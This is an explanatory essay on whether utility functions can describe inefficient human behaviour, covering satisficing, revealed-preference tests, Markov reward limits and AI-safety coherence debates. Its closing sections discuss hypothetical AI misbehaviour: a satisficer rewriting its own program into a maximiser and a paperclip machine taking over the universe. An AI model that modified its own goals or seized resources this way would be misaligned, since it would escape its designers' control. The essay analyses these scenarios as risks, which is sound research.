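# Can a utility function capture the inefficiency of human behaviour?

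## What does it mean to describe human behaviour with a utility function?

A utility function is a rule that gives each option a number, with higher numbers for the options a person prefers. Economists use utility functions to predict what people will buy, philosophers to work out what a rational person would choose, and AI researchers to specify a machine's goals. The idea developed around agents who choose well. Real people hurry, get bored, bear grudges and give things away, which raises the question of whether we can describe their behaviour as maximising a utility function, or whether such a function only describes a more orderly person.

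A shopper buys a kettle for £30 in the first shop he enters, while the shop round the corner sells the same kettle for £22. A player in a laboratory game sees another player keep his money while everyone else pays into a common pot, and she gives up £1 of her own winnings so that he loses £3. Economists call this costly punishment. She will never meet him again, so she gains nothing later if the punishment changes his behaviour. A donor pushes £50 in an unmarked envelope through a charity's letterbox and tells nobody. All three end up with less money than they could have had, but it is much less clear that all three made a mistake.

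### Three outcomes and some numbers

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella as its standard example. She would most like to stay dry without carrying an umbrella, then to stay dry while carrying one, and would least like to get wet. If she knew the weather, any three descending numbers, such as 10, 5 and 0 or 8, 4 and 2, would describe her preferences equally well.

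Under uncertainty the choice of numbers starts to matter. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

Suppose the chance of rain is 60 per cent. If her utilities are 10 for staying dry without the umbrella, 5 for carrying it and 0 for getting wet, taking it is worth 5 for certain and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If they are 8, 4 and 2, taking it is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. The outcomes are ranked in the same order both times, but the better choice changes because it also depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between the utilities.

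The numbers measure how much risk of a soaking she will accept to keep her hands free. To see this, we can offer her a gamble between the best outcome and the worst, and ask what chance of the best would make the gamble exactly as attractive as a certain walk with the umbrella. That chance is one half on the first set of numbers and one third on the second, where 4 is a third of the way from 2 to 8. The forecast gives her a 40 per cent chance of staying dry without the umbrella, so she would take it if she needs a chance of one half and leave it at home if she needs only one third.

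In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences among gambles meet four conditions:

- **Completeness.** Of any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- **Continuity.** If she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
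- **Independence.** If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, when the rest of the gamble is identical.

For such a person there is a function *u* such that she prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected *u* is higher. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, gives a function that describes the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. The question put to the walker contains most of the proof. Continuity guarantees that some gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good to her as the middle one. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble serves as the middle outcome's utility, and independence justifies ranking gambles by their expected utility.

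A utility function can represent a person's preferences only if they meet certain conditions. One is completeness, which requires the person to be able to compare any two options. This is demanding when the options are very different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* expresses doubt that an agent should be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty, though it finds completeness more compelling for a choice among investment portfolios. People also violate the conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that expected utility theory predicts many real-life choices badly, but adds that this does not settle how people ought to choose.

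The four conditions restrict only the pattern of a person's preferences, not their content. Somebody can prefer giving to charity over lavish dinners, or prefer his own death to his child's, and still maximise expected utility. Anyone who objects that the anonymous donor cannot be maximising utility because he gives his money away is confusing utility with money, which may not be what the donor wants.

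### Three uses of one word

The bare definition of a utility function is harmless, but "trouble comes when people assume more specific meanings" (Gooen, *Distinctions when discussing utility functions*, 2024). Three such meanings cause most of the trouble.

In the weakest sense, a utility function is a summary of a person's choices. Economists observe what he chooses, infer what he prefers (the method of revealed preference) and represent those preferences with numbers. They need not assume that he has any numbers in his head. In the classic defence of this approach, Milton Friedman (1953, quoted in *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) argued that a theory's assumptions are never realistic, and that it should be judged by whether its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose. People need only behave as if they were maximising utility.

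Others use the term for a mental process in which a person attaches values to outcomes, and those values help to cause the person's choices. Psychologists can test this claim in ways other than checking predictions of what people buy.

The oldest use of utility is as a standard of what is good for a person. The classical utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick used the word to mean pleasure or happiness. The philosopher John Broome interprets utilities as measures of how good options objectively are, so a person could in principle prefer an option with lower utility. Most decision theorists today use utility to mean only preference.

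When someone slides from one use of utility to the next, a new claim about the shopper can look like a restatement of the last. If utility merely summarises his choices, the £30 kettle had the highest utility for him by definition, because he chose it. It doesn't follow that he wanted the £30 kettle most. That is a claim about his mind, and it is false, since he would have bought the £22 one had he known about it. Nor does it follow that he is better off for having bought the kettle there. He is £8 worse off, unless avoiding the time and trouble of walking round the corner was worth more than £8 to him.

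Conversely, a utility function may describe people even though they do not calculate utilities. Sotala (2010), in *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, accepted that an enormously complex function could in principle model a person's preferences. But he argued that such a model is misleading because it treats values as fixed when they change, and leaves out deliberation and indecision. He thought decision field theory was more realistic. In this psychological model, attention moves between the possible payoffs, and preference for each option builds until one crosses a threshold. The threshold is higher for more important decisions, so people think longer when more is at stake. A reader objected that microeconomists predict behaviour quite well from a far simpler assumption, and Sotala conceded that treating people as having utility functions can sometimes be useful. The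 two positions hardly conflict, since Sotala was mostly describing how people decide and his critic was defending a summary of what they end up doing. The *Utility Functions* entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, similarly rates the concept as poor for individuals but useful for people in groups, as in economics.

### Stopping at good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon complained that economists credited people with near-complete knowledge, stable preferences and the skill to compute the best available option. He saw no evidence that people perform such computations when a choice is at all complex. He wanted a theory of choice that assumed only the information and computing power that real organisms have. This subject is called bounded rationality, a term that first appeared in his 1957 book, according to Competition Policy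 International. It covers decisions by any agent with limited time, information, attention or computing power.

Herbert Simon's best-known proposal is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. The chooser scores each outcome 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it is not, and the boundary between the two is called the aspiration level. Simon's example was a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Simon defended the two-value scale against the economist's objection that it ignores how much better $25,000 is than $16,000. He pointed out that offers may arrive one at a time and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before hearing the next, in which case he never gets to compare the two.

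The saving in effort can be huge. Simon estimated that there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player. When he looked for a clearly good move instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than a hundred lines of play in each of the two positions he tried.

Simon's appendix shows why it is hard to say whether satisficing counts as an error. He worked out the best acceptance price for the house seller. On any given day, it equals the amount the seller can expect to get if he does not sell that day and sets his later prices perfectly. He can calculate it by working backwards from a final day on which he is sure to sell, but only if he knows the probabilities of the offers he might receive on every day still to come. A seller without that knowledge starts high, watches what people offer and adjusts. He will often get less than a seller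 who could calculate the best price, but calling this a failure of rationality means blaming him for not using information he did not have.

Artinger and colleagues generalise this. Satisficing typically does worse than optimising when a person knows all the options, their possible consequences and the probabilities. But it can beat more elaborate methods when he cannot know these things, or when no person or computer could do the calculation. They also quote Simon's later remark that "bounded rationality is not irrationality", which was his objection to treating every departure from the textbook as a flaw. So the price of the kettle alone doesn't show that the shopper chose badly. His choice is harder to defend if he already knew the shops and their prices than if he had just arrived in town.

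### Inefficient by which measure?

"Inefficient" needs to be defined as carefully as "utility". All three people are clearly inefficient in terms of money, but it is harder to tell whether they are inefficient in terms of biological fitness, which is roughly how many descendants an organism leaves. Punishing one stranger may bring the punisher nothing, but a general readiness to punish may have benefited her ancestors in small groups where everyone heard about it. Biologists studying such behaviour have to decide whether they are judging the act or the disposition.

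The remaining measure is the person's own utility. Behaviour is inefficient on this measure if the person got less of what he wanted than he could have. The donor may have wasted nothing, because he wanted the charity to have the £50 and it does. The punisher may have bought exactly what she wanted at a price she thought fair. The shopper seems the most likely of the three to have lost by his own standards, but even he may have valued the quarter of an hour more than the £8.

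According to *The roots of rationality*, economists define rationality as consistency of choice, whatever process lies behind it, while biologists define it as behaviour that promotes fitness. Philosophers and psychologists look at the quality of the reasoning. A spendthrift whose choices are consistent can therefore be rational in the economic sense but not in the biological one.

Own utility is the most important measure for telling preferences from mistakes, but an outside observer cannot apply it without further help. Counting money doesn't require knowing what the person wants, whereas counting lost utility requires the person's utility function. If the observer infers that function by assuming that the person always chose what was best for them, the calculated loss will always be zero, for the shopper as for everyone else.

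### What the function covers, and why AI designers want one

Whether a utility function can fit someone's behaviour depends on its domain, the set of things the function may depend on. If the domain includes only the donor's own money, a function that rises with money cannot explain his donation, and one that falls with money cannot explain why he collected his wages. If the domain also includes what the charity receives, a function can explain both. The function has to fit the agent's policy, a complete description of what the agent does in every situation, including situations that never come up. For the shopper, this would cover what he does if the first kettle costs £60, if it is raining, or if a friend has told him about the shop round the corner.

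In machine learning, the counterpart of a utility function is a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and these numbers are added up over time. Designers of AI systems would like a reward function for human values because it could, at least in principle, score outcomes in situations that no person has faced, where a record of human behaviour offers no direct guidance. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the dominant approach to making AI systems act on human values. Several common training methods try to infer the rewards from what people do or say they prefer, on the assumption that people approximately maximise a sum of rewards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that utility functions leave out too much of what people value. Using a reward function in new situations also makes errors in it more serious,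 because a machine would rely on it most where there is no human example to check it against.

### When a problem has no good answer

Inferring a utility function from behaviour means working backwards from effects to causes, and problems of this kind can fail in ways that more effort cannot fix. Early in the twentieth century, the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard set three conditions for a well-posed problem: a solution must exist, it must be unique, and it must be stable, meaning that a small change in the data produces only a small change in the answer. A problem that breaks any of these conditions is ill-posed. For example, two numbers cannot be recovered from the fact that they add up to ten, because many pairs have that sum. Finding where two almost parallel lines cross has a unique solution, but it is unstable, because a tiny error in drawing either line can move the crossing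 point a long way.

Simon's search rule did not guarantee that any option would be satisfactory, or that only one would be. He addressed this by letting the aspiration level fall when the search goes badly and rise when it goes well. These problems of existence and uniqueness are harder to solve for human behaviour as a whole.

The first question is whether any utility function fits the behaviour of the shopper, the punisher and the donor. With a wide enough domain, finding one is almost trivial, because a function can score whatever a person did as the best option. The more pressing problem is therefore uniqueness, since different functions can fit the same behaviour. A shopper who wanted the cheapest kettle but searched badly can make the same purchase as one who wanted to be home by four and succeeded. Even if an observer has a reason to choose one of these explanations, the choice may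 not be stable, because a slightly different assumption about how carelessly people shop could reverse it.

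## Can any behaviour be written as maximising some utility function?

Yes, provided that the agent doesn't choose at random and that the function may depend on everything that has happened so far. The proof is short. Let *h* stand for a history, meaning everything the agent has seen and done up to now, and let *a* stand for an action it could take next. Then define

R(h, a) = 1 if the agent's policy takes action a after history h, and 0 if it does not.

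An agent that follows its policy earns 1 at every step. Over a fixed number of steps nobody can earn more, so the policy maximises total reward, whatever the policy happens to be. For the shopper, part of the function might look like this:

| What has happened so far | What he does | Reward for doing it | Reward for anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first shop has the kettle at £30 | Buys it | 1 | 0 |
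| The first shop has it at £60 | Leaves and tries the next shop | 1 | 0 |
| The first shop has it at £60 and it is raining | Buys it anyway | 1 | 0 |
| A friend has told him about the £22 kettle | Walks past the first shop | 1 | 0 |

If each step that follows the shopper's policy scores a point, a longer route that departs from the policy can score more than one that follows it throughout. The shopper enters the shop, buys the kettle and goes home, which scores 3 points. Suppose he had instead walked out after entering, gone round the corner, bought the £22 kettle and gone home. Walking out scores 0, but his policy also covers what he would do after that. If he would then try the next shop, buy there and go home, those steps score 1 each and the detour scores 4 points in all. Giving no points after the first departure from the policy fixes this, because the detour then scores only the single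 point for entering the first shop.

### Why the construction is empty

An observer can fill in the second column only if they already know what the shopper will do. If he had bought the £22 kettle, the 1 would have gone there instead. Knowing three rows of the table doesn't help to fill in the fourth. With an ordinary utility function, by contrast, someone who learns from a few purchases that the shopper values his time at £40 an hour can guess what he will do in a shop he has never visited.

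The function also can't classify any act as a mistake, because the calculated loss is always zero. If he picks up a toaster by mistake because it comes in a similar box, then swears when he opens it at home, both picking it up and swearing score 1.

Hodgson (2025), in *Altruism and morality*, makes a similar complaint about economics. If someone in an experiment takes an option worth $4 over one worth $5, an economist can suppose that she enjoys losing or likes to see others win. If a diner orders steak one day and fish the next, the economist can suppose that he saw a television report about mad cow disease in between. Hodgson concludes that no evidence could refute the bare claim that people maximise utility. He thinks the claim could still be false, and so isn't a tautology, because people might not be maximising anything even if their behaviour fits it.

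Economists such as Gary Becker made testable predictions using utility maximisation, but Hodgson rightly argues that the predictions came from their extra assumptions. But this also means that a utility function with suitable extra assumptions can fail a test.

### The argument from coherence

The construction is best known in AI safety for its part in a dispute about superintelligent machines. The dispute starts from coherence arguments, which hold that anyone who departs from expected utility theory will lose out by their own standards. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each improvement. She starts with tea and pays to swap it for cocoa, then for coffee, then for tea again, which leaves her with the same drink and 3p less. A very capable AI would notice losses like this and stop them, so we should expect it to look like an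 expected utility maximiser. This alarms many people, because a machine that pursues a slightly wrong goal with great skill could do enormous damage.

Rohin Shah (2018) argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that an agent can maximise expected utility without being goal-directed. A robot that only twitches maximises expected utility, since some utility function assigns 1 to each twitch. So does an agent that always takes the action whose name begins with the letter A. Nobody can exploit either agent, and neither has a goal in the ordinary sense. If every system counts as an expected utility maximiser, learning that an AI is one doesn't help us determine whether it has goals.

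This seems to make von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem redundant. Shah replied that most of its conditions concern gambles, while an observer watching a policy in a predictable world sees only one history. The only condition left is transitivity, which the observer can satisfy by ranking the history that happened above all those that didn't. The theorem constrains behaviour more when outcomes are snapshots of the world. But Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI would care only about snapshots, and thought that utility functions over them leave out some of what matters.

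He objected to concluding from rationality alone that future AI systems will have goals, but he did not claim that they will have none. People might well choose to build systems with goals, and he expected a system with an explicitly written utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because a function someone can write down has to be fairly simple.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that Shah had asked what coherence logically implies, when the important question is what it makes likely. A consideration can make some behaviours much more common than others without ruling any out. She also argued that an agent can look coherent without being so. In her example, an assistant bot agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes at $7, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evening. It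 now pays $6 for a membership no better than the $5 one. An observer could say that the bot wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if its internal preference is to keep its owner's money, the bot has a reason to change and will probably behave differently in future.

Grace's reply requires preferences that exist separately from behaviour. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to go to the mountains and the other wants to go to the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the argument is over. The comparison is persuasive for people, who often do feel torn and try to resolve it. But watching the parked cars isn't enough to tell the couples apart, and Grace admits that it is unclear which parts of a creature should count as its preferences. She also notes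 that the pressure towards coherence can't be very strong, since it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), also accepted Shah's logic but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Another common reply is that training and natural selection reward results, so they weed out agents that run in circles, even if those agents prefer to. That is a good reason to expect AI systems with goals, but it relies on a claim about how they are produced, which is the kind of extra premise Shah said the argument needed. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) says that no theorem shows that any agent who can't be represented as an expected utility maximiser is liable to pursue a strategy that some other available strategy beats, although AI safety writers often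 cite theorems as showing this.

### A claim that can fail

Utility maximisation rules out some behaviour only if the observer limits what the utility function may depend on and assumes something about its shape. If the utility of the woman with the hot drinks may depend on her whole history, she may simply enjoy swapping drinks. If it may depend only on the drink in her hand and the money in her purse, she might still like having less money. Her behaviour is impossible to fit only if we also assume that she prefers more money.

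For shopping, economists let the utility function depend only on the quantities a person buys, and assume that more is better. Suppose an observer has a record of her purchases. On occasion *t* she faced prices pₜ and bought the bundle xₜ, which cost pₜ·xₜ (each price times its quantity, added up). If another bundle xₛ would have cost no more at those prices, she could have bought it but chose xₜ, so xₜ is "directly revealed preferred" to xₛ. If xₛ would have cost strictly less, the preference is strict, because she could have had xₛ and something extra. Transitivity extends these preferences, so if xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, and xₛ to xᵣ, then xₜ is also revealed preferred to xᵣ.

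The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, is the condition that these preferences never contradict each other:

If xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, directly or through a chain, then xₛ is not strictly directly revealed preferred to xₜ.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that this is all a utility function needs. In the form that Hal Varian later gave the theorem, a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function, rising with every quantity, makes each purchase the best one she could afford. The proof builds the function. If the record satisfies GARP, there are numbers Uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that, for every pair of purchases,

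Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

Uₜ is the utility of purchase *t*, and λₜ is roughly what an extra pound was worth to her that day. We can define the utility of any bundle x as the smallest value of Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) across all the occasions. The inequalities guarantee that each purchase xₜ has utility Uₜ. Any bundle she could have bought instead cost no more than xₜ, so the last term is zero or negative and the bundle's utility is at most Uₜ. Each purchase therefore had the highest utility she could afford. The harder half of the proof is finding values of Uₜ and λₜ that satisfy the inequalities.

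Two purchases are enough to fail the test. On Monday apples cost £1 and oranges £2, and a woman buys 2 apples and 4 oranges for £10. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she spends £10 on 4 apples and 2 oranges. On each day she could have bought the other day's bundle for £8, so Monday's purchase reveals that she strictly prefers Monday's bundle, and Tuesday's purchase reveals the opposite. No utility function that depends only on the amounts of fruit, and increases with them, can fit both purchases.

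Afriat also suggested a measure of how badly a record fails. It shrinks each budget to a fraction *e* of what the person spent, and counts a rejected bundle as affordable only if it fits in the smaller budget. Afriat's efficiency index is the largest *e* at which the contradictions disappear. Here the shrunken budget is 10*e* and the rejected bundle costs 8. When *e* is above 0.8, each bundle is still strictly preferred to the other. At 0.8 she can only just afford the rejected bundle, so her choices are consistent with indifference and the index is 0.8.

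The missing 20 per cent is waste in the following sense. Suppose her tastes stayed the same and Tuesday's choice shows what they are. Then on Monday she could have had a bundle she liked better for £8 and kept £2. If Monday's choice shows her tastes, she wasted the £2 on Tuesday. The index can't tell which day went wrong. We can also write down a function that fits her to within 20 per cent:

u(apples, oranges) = the smaller of (apples + 2 × oranges) and (2 × apples + oranges).

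Both of her bundles score 8. She could have reached that score with £8 at either day's prices, and with the full £10 she could have reached 10, for instance by buying 4 apples and 3 oranges on Monday.

All this assumes that only fruit matters. If she was cooking for different guests on the two days, she may have wasted nothing. A perfect score doesn't prove that someone shops well, either. The man with the kettle scores 1 because he made only one purchase, which leaves nothing for it to be inconsistent with. He would fail only if the observer counted the £22 kettle among his options, since he would then have turned down the same kettle plus £8. The record of his purchases doesn't show whether a shop he didn't know about was one of his options.

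### How consistent are people?

Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave this kind of test to 1,182 adults from a large panel of Dutch households. Each participant made 25 choices online, each time dividing a budget between two accounts. They knew that only one account would pay out and that each was equally likely to be the one. The exchange rate between the accounts acted as a price and changed from round to round.

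The average efficiency index was 0.881, so the researchers had to shrink budgets by about 12 per cent to make the choices consistent with each other. Men, younger people, people with higher incomes and people with more education were more consistent. Households whose scores were one standard deviation higher also had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth, after allowing for current income, education and family structure. The figure changed little when the researchers also allowed for past income, attitudes to risk and personality.

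Choi and colleagues treated the scores as a measure of how well people make decisions, and the link with wealth gives that some support. But the link is a correlation, and whatever makes people careful in an online experiment may separately make them careful with their savings. Consistency scores also miss some obvious errors. Someone who always puts everything in the first account is consistent, but when the second account is cheaper, he could have had the same chance of a larger sum by choosing it. To catch such errors, the researchers added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the two accounts swapped, and tested the combined record.

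What makes the experiment informative is that the participants could have failed. Its domain was the money in two accounts, and the researchers fixed it before anyone chose. (Economists have run the same test on people's gifts to others, and more recently on language models.)

### When the menu changes the option

Behaviour can fail tests of this kind without being foolish. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who politely takes nothing from a fruit basket because only one apple is left. He would have taken an apple if there had been two. No function that depends only on what he eats can fit this, because eating nothing would have to score higher than eating an apple in the first case and lower in the second. He breaks a standard condition on choice, that someone who picks an option from a menu should still pick it when other options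 are removed.

In another of Sen's examples, a man accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea. If the acquaintance had offered him a choice of tea or cocaine, he would have gone home, because he would have learned something about his host that made him not want to stay. The guest with the apple learns nothing from the basket, but taking an apple is rude only when it is the last one. Sen concluded that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without knowing what the person was trying to do.

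An economist can account for both men's choices by widening the domain. If "the last apple" and "one of two apples" are different options, the guest may rank the first below taking nothing and the second above it. John Broome saw that options can always be divided further in this way. In one of his examples, Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. Yet he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences form a circle, like those of the woman with the drinks. But Maurice can say that staying at home after turning down the mountains isn't the same as staying at home after turning down Rome. He then has four options, and his preferences among them no longer form a circle.

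Anyone can make any pair of choices look consistent by redescribing the outcomes. Grace gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly back. The airline hasn't exploited him if he wanted a trip to Paris. Broome argued in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that transitivity rules nothing out unless we limit how outcomes can be redescribed. He proposed that we treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might be such a difference, but getting an apple on a Monday rather than a Tuesday is not, unless something about the days matters.

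Broome's rule gives the condition some force again, but somebody has to decide which differences it is rational to care about. Sen's guest passes because most people think manners are a good reason to leave an apple. If a guest refused apples only when the basket held a prime number of grapes, his choices would fit a utility function just as well. We would call him odd, but that judgement comes from the observer rather than from his choices.

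### What no function can single out

The universal construction works only for an agent that doesn't choose at random, because expected utility is linear in probabilities. A gamble is worth the weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, a property that Wahde (2007), in *Utility and Rational Decision-Making*, calls affine. Suppose a red kettle is worth 5 to someone and a blue one 3. Tossing a fair coin between them is worth 4, so they should take the red one. If both kettles are worth 5, the coin toss is also worth 5, but so is taking the red one every time or nine times in ten. A random choice can therefore be one of the best options but never the only best one. An expected utility function can allow a person to choose the red kettle 70 per cent of the time, but it can't explain why they choose it at that rate rather than another.

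One solution is to redescribe the outcomes again. The economist Mark Machina (1989) imagined a mother with two children and a single treat, who strictly prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either child. If "getting the treat by a fair toss" is a different outcome from "getting it because Mum chose you", she can be maximising expected utility. This redescription is plausible for a mother who cares about fairness, but less so for someone who gives different answers to the same dull question because his attention wandered.

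Machine learning has a stricter version of the problem, because it usually uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action (and sometimes the next state), not on how the agent got there. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways of stating a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the sequences of states and actions an agent might go through. For each, they proved that some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward. They also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward when there is one and report when there isn't.

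For example, suppose a designer wants a robot to use the same shop on Monday and Tuesday, and doesn't mind whether it is shop A or shop B. Let m_A and m_B be the rewards for using each shop on Monday, and t_A and t_B the rewards on Tuesday. The totals for using the same shop twice, m_A + t_A and m_B + t_B, must both be higher than the totals for switching, m_A + t_B and m_B + t_A. But each pair of totals adds up to m_A + m_B + t_A + t_B, so no choice of rewards can make both totals in the first pair higher than both in the second.

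Abel and colleagues give an example in which a robot chooses A or B on each of two days, and three of the four possible policies are acceptable: all except choosing B both times. Any reward that makes those three equally good makes the fourth equally good too. The designer can still get most of what she wants if she doesn't require the acceptable policies to be equally good. If A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0 on each day, the acceptable policies total 2, 1 and 1, and the forbidden one totals 0.

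These results don't conflict with the table for the shopper. A designer who wants a single policy can always assign a reward of 1 to each act it prescribes and 0 to every other act. Sets and rankings are harder because they involve comparisons among policies that nobody follows. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses a case in which two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. Both receive the same reward, so no Markov reward can rank one above the other. People make such comparisons when, for example, they think it better to be someone who would hand in a lost wallet, even if they never find one.

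Designers can respond by using more than one number. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several Markov rewards used together can characterise any set of deterministic policies. Designers can also include more of the past in the state. The robot's problem disappears if Tuesday's reward can depend on where it shopped on Monday. If the state includes the whole history, the reward can depend on all of it, as in the construction that fits any behaviour. But the table of rewards then becomes enormous. With ten possible actions a day, there are 10³⁰ different histories after thirty days, and Abel and colleagues doubt for this reason that a machine could reasonably be expected to learn such a function.

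## What happens when failing to optimise is made a goal?

Some utility function fits almost any behaviour, so a designer who wants a machine to act like a person might try to write human failings into its utility function, giving it a higher score for choosing slightly badly. The case against this has three steps, which are this report's own reasoning rather than a result from the literature.

### Failing at what?

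A father plays draughts with his six-year-old and lets her win. He fails as a draughts player but does very well at his aim of losing without her noticing. We can't say whether he failed to optimise until we specify which function he was supposed to maximise.

For a given utility function U, we can measure how far a choice x falls short:

shortfall(x) = (the highest U available) − U(x)

A choice fails by U when its shortfall, measured by U, is above zero. Suppose an observer replaces U with a function V that the agent's behaviour maximises, like the table that gave the shopper a point for whatever he did. The shortfall measured by V is zero, but the shortfall measured by U is the same as before, because the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

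### Paying for failure

The designer could instead keep U and reward the agent for its shortfall. If the options are worth 10, 7 and 0, their shortfalls are 0, 3 and 10, so the agent takes the option worth 0 every time. This takes skill, because the agent has to identify the worst option as reliably as a maximiser identifies the best. A pupil who guesses on a hundred questions, each with four possible answers, will get about 25 right. A pupil who gets none right almost certainly knew the answers, since the chance of doing that by guessing is less than one in a trillion.

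A more modest designer might tell the agent to fall short by as much as people do. Suppose a woman faces this choice twelve times. She takes the 10 the six times it is easy. The other six times, the values are in small print, and she takes the 10 once, the 7 twice and the 0 three times. Her shortfalls add up to 36, an average of 3 per choice. An agent that loses points whenever its shortfall differs from 3 will match her average by taking the 7 all twelve times. It avoids her worst mistakes but gets even the easy choices wrong. If a friend reads her the small print, her shortfall drops to zero, while the agent's stays at 3.

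Suppose the designer changes the target shortfall to 0 for easy choices and 6 for hard ones, which were her averages. The agent now takes the 10 on every easy choice, but it takes the 7 on every hard one, because a shortfall of 3 is closer to 6 than a shortfall of 10 is. To reproduce her actual mixture of choices, the designer has to specify it, which requires a model of when and how she goes wrong. The utility function then only makes the agent copy that model.

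### A goal that refers to itself

So far the agent has failed by one function while succeeding by another. Perhaps the designer wants an agent that fails by its own standards, with only one function involved. In the simplest version, the function has to satisfy this requirement:

U(x) = 1 if x does not maximise U, and U(x) = 0 if it does.

The only solution is U = 0 everywhere. If some option scored 1, the highest possible score, it would maximise U, so the requirement would give it 0, which is a contradiction. Every option must therefore score 0. This satisfies the requirement, because when all the options score 0, they all maximise U and so should all score 0.

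Making the reward for failing to optimise depend on the size of the shortfall doesn't help. If each option's utility equals its shortfall from the highest available utility, M, then U(x) = M − U(x), so every option has utility M/2. The highest utility is therefore also M/2, so M = M/2, and every option has utility 0.

An agent with this function is indifferent between all its options. Indifference is compatible with any twelve choices the woman could have made, so it predicts nothing. It also describes her poorly, since she would have liked the 10.

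Someone can be bound to fail by their own utility function without wanting to fail. In *Rationality within Reason*, Schmidtz (1992) borrows John Pollock's example of an immortal man who owns a bottle of wine that improves every day for ever. Whenever he drinks it, he would have done better to wait another day, so no option maximises his utility. He still wants the best wine he can get, and Schmidtz thinks he should set a deadline and open the bottle on New Year's Eve, because otherwise he would never drink it.

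### Aiming for good enough

A designer can avoid rewarding failure by simply not rewarding success beyond a certain point. Simon's two-value scale becomes a utility function if we write

V(x) = 1 if U(x) is at least t, and 0 otherwise,

where t is the threshold. If t is 6, the options worth 10 and 7 both score 1 and the option worth 0 scores 0. An agent that maximises V may take the 7, and V doesn't count this as a mistake.

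But V doesn't determine which of the two good options the agent takes. Simon's satisficer takes whichever it finds first, so its choice depends on the search order, which V doesn't represent. A low threshold also doesn't guarantee low effort. When outcomes are uncertain, an agent that maximises the expected value of V maximises its chance of reaching the threshold, and it can nearly always raise that chance a little.

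In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong discussed machines that make paperclips, a stock example in the field. A reader suggested building a machine that wants exactly nine paperclips and no more. Armstrong replied that it would take over the universe to build better and better ways of checking that there were exactly nine. A person who wants a good-enough kettle also wants to stop thinking about kettles, and a threshold for how good the kettle must be leaves that out.

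### Why a satisficer might become a maximiser

The satisficer in Armstrong's post works differently. It is content when the expected number of paperclips reaches 9, for instance when it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten, so it has no need to keep counting. His worry was how it would get there. If it can rewrite its own program, one easy way to reach the target is to turn itself into a maximiser, because

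expected U if the agent maximises U ≥ expected U if the agent satisfices U.

A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes another. Armstrong argued that a satisficer can therefore raise its expected utility by becoming a maximiser, except where others penalise agents for being maximisers. He concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their programming very carefully rules out this change.

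The inequality shows that becoming a maximiser is a good way to reach the target, but not that the agent needs to become one. A commenter called BruceyB gave an example where it does need to. Sally the satisficer, whose target is 9 paperclips, goes on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns that down she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because it meets her target, so she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for the 10 and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so Sally can reach her target only by rewriting herself as a maximiser.

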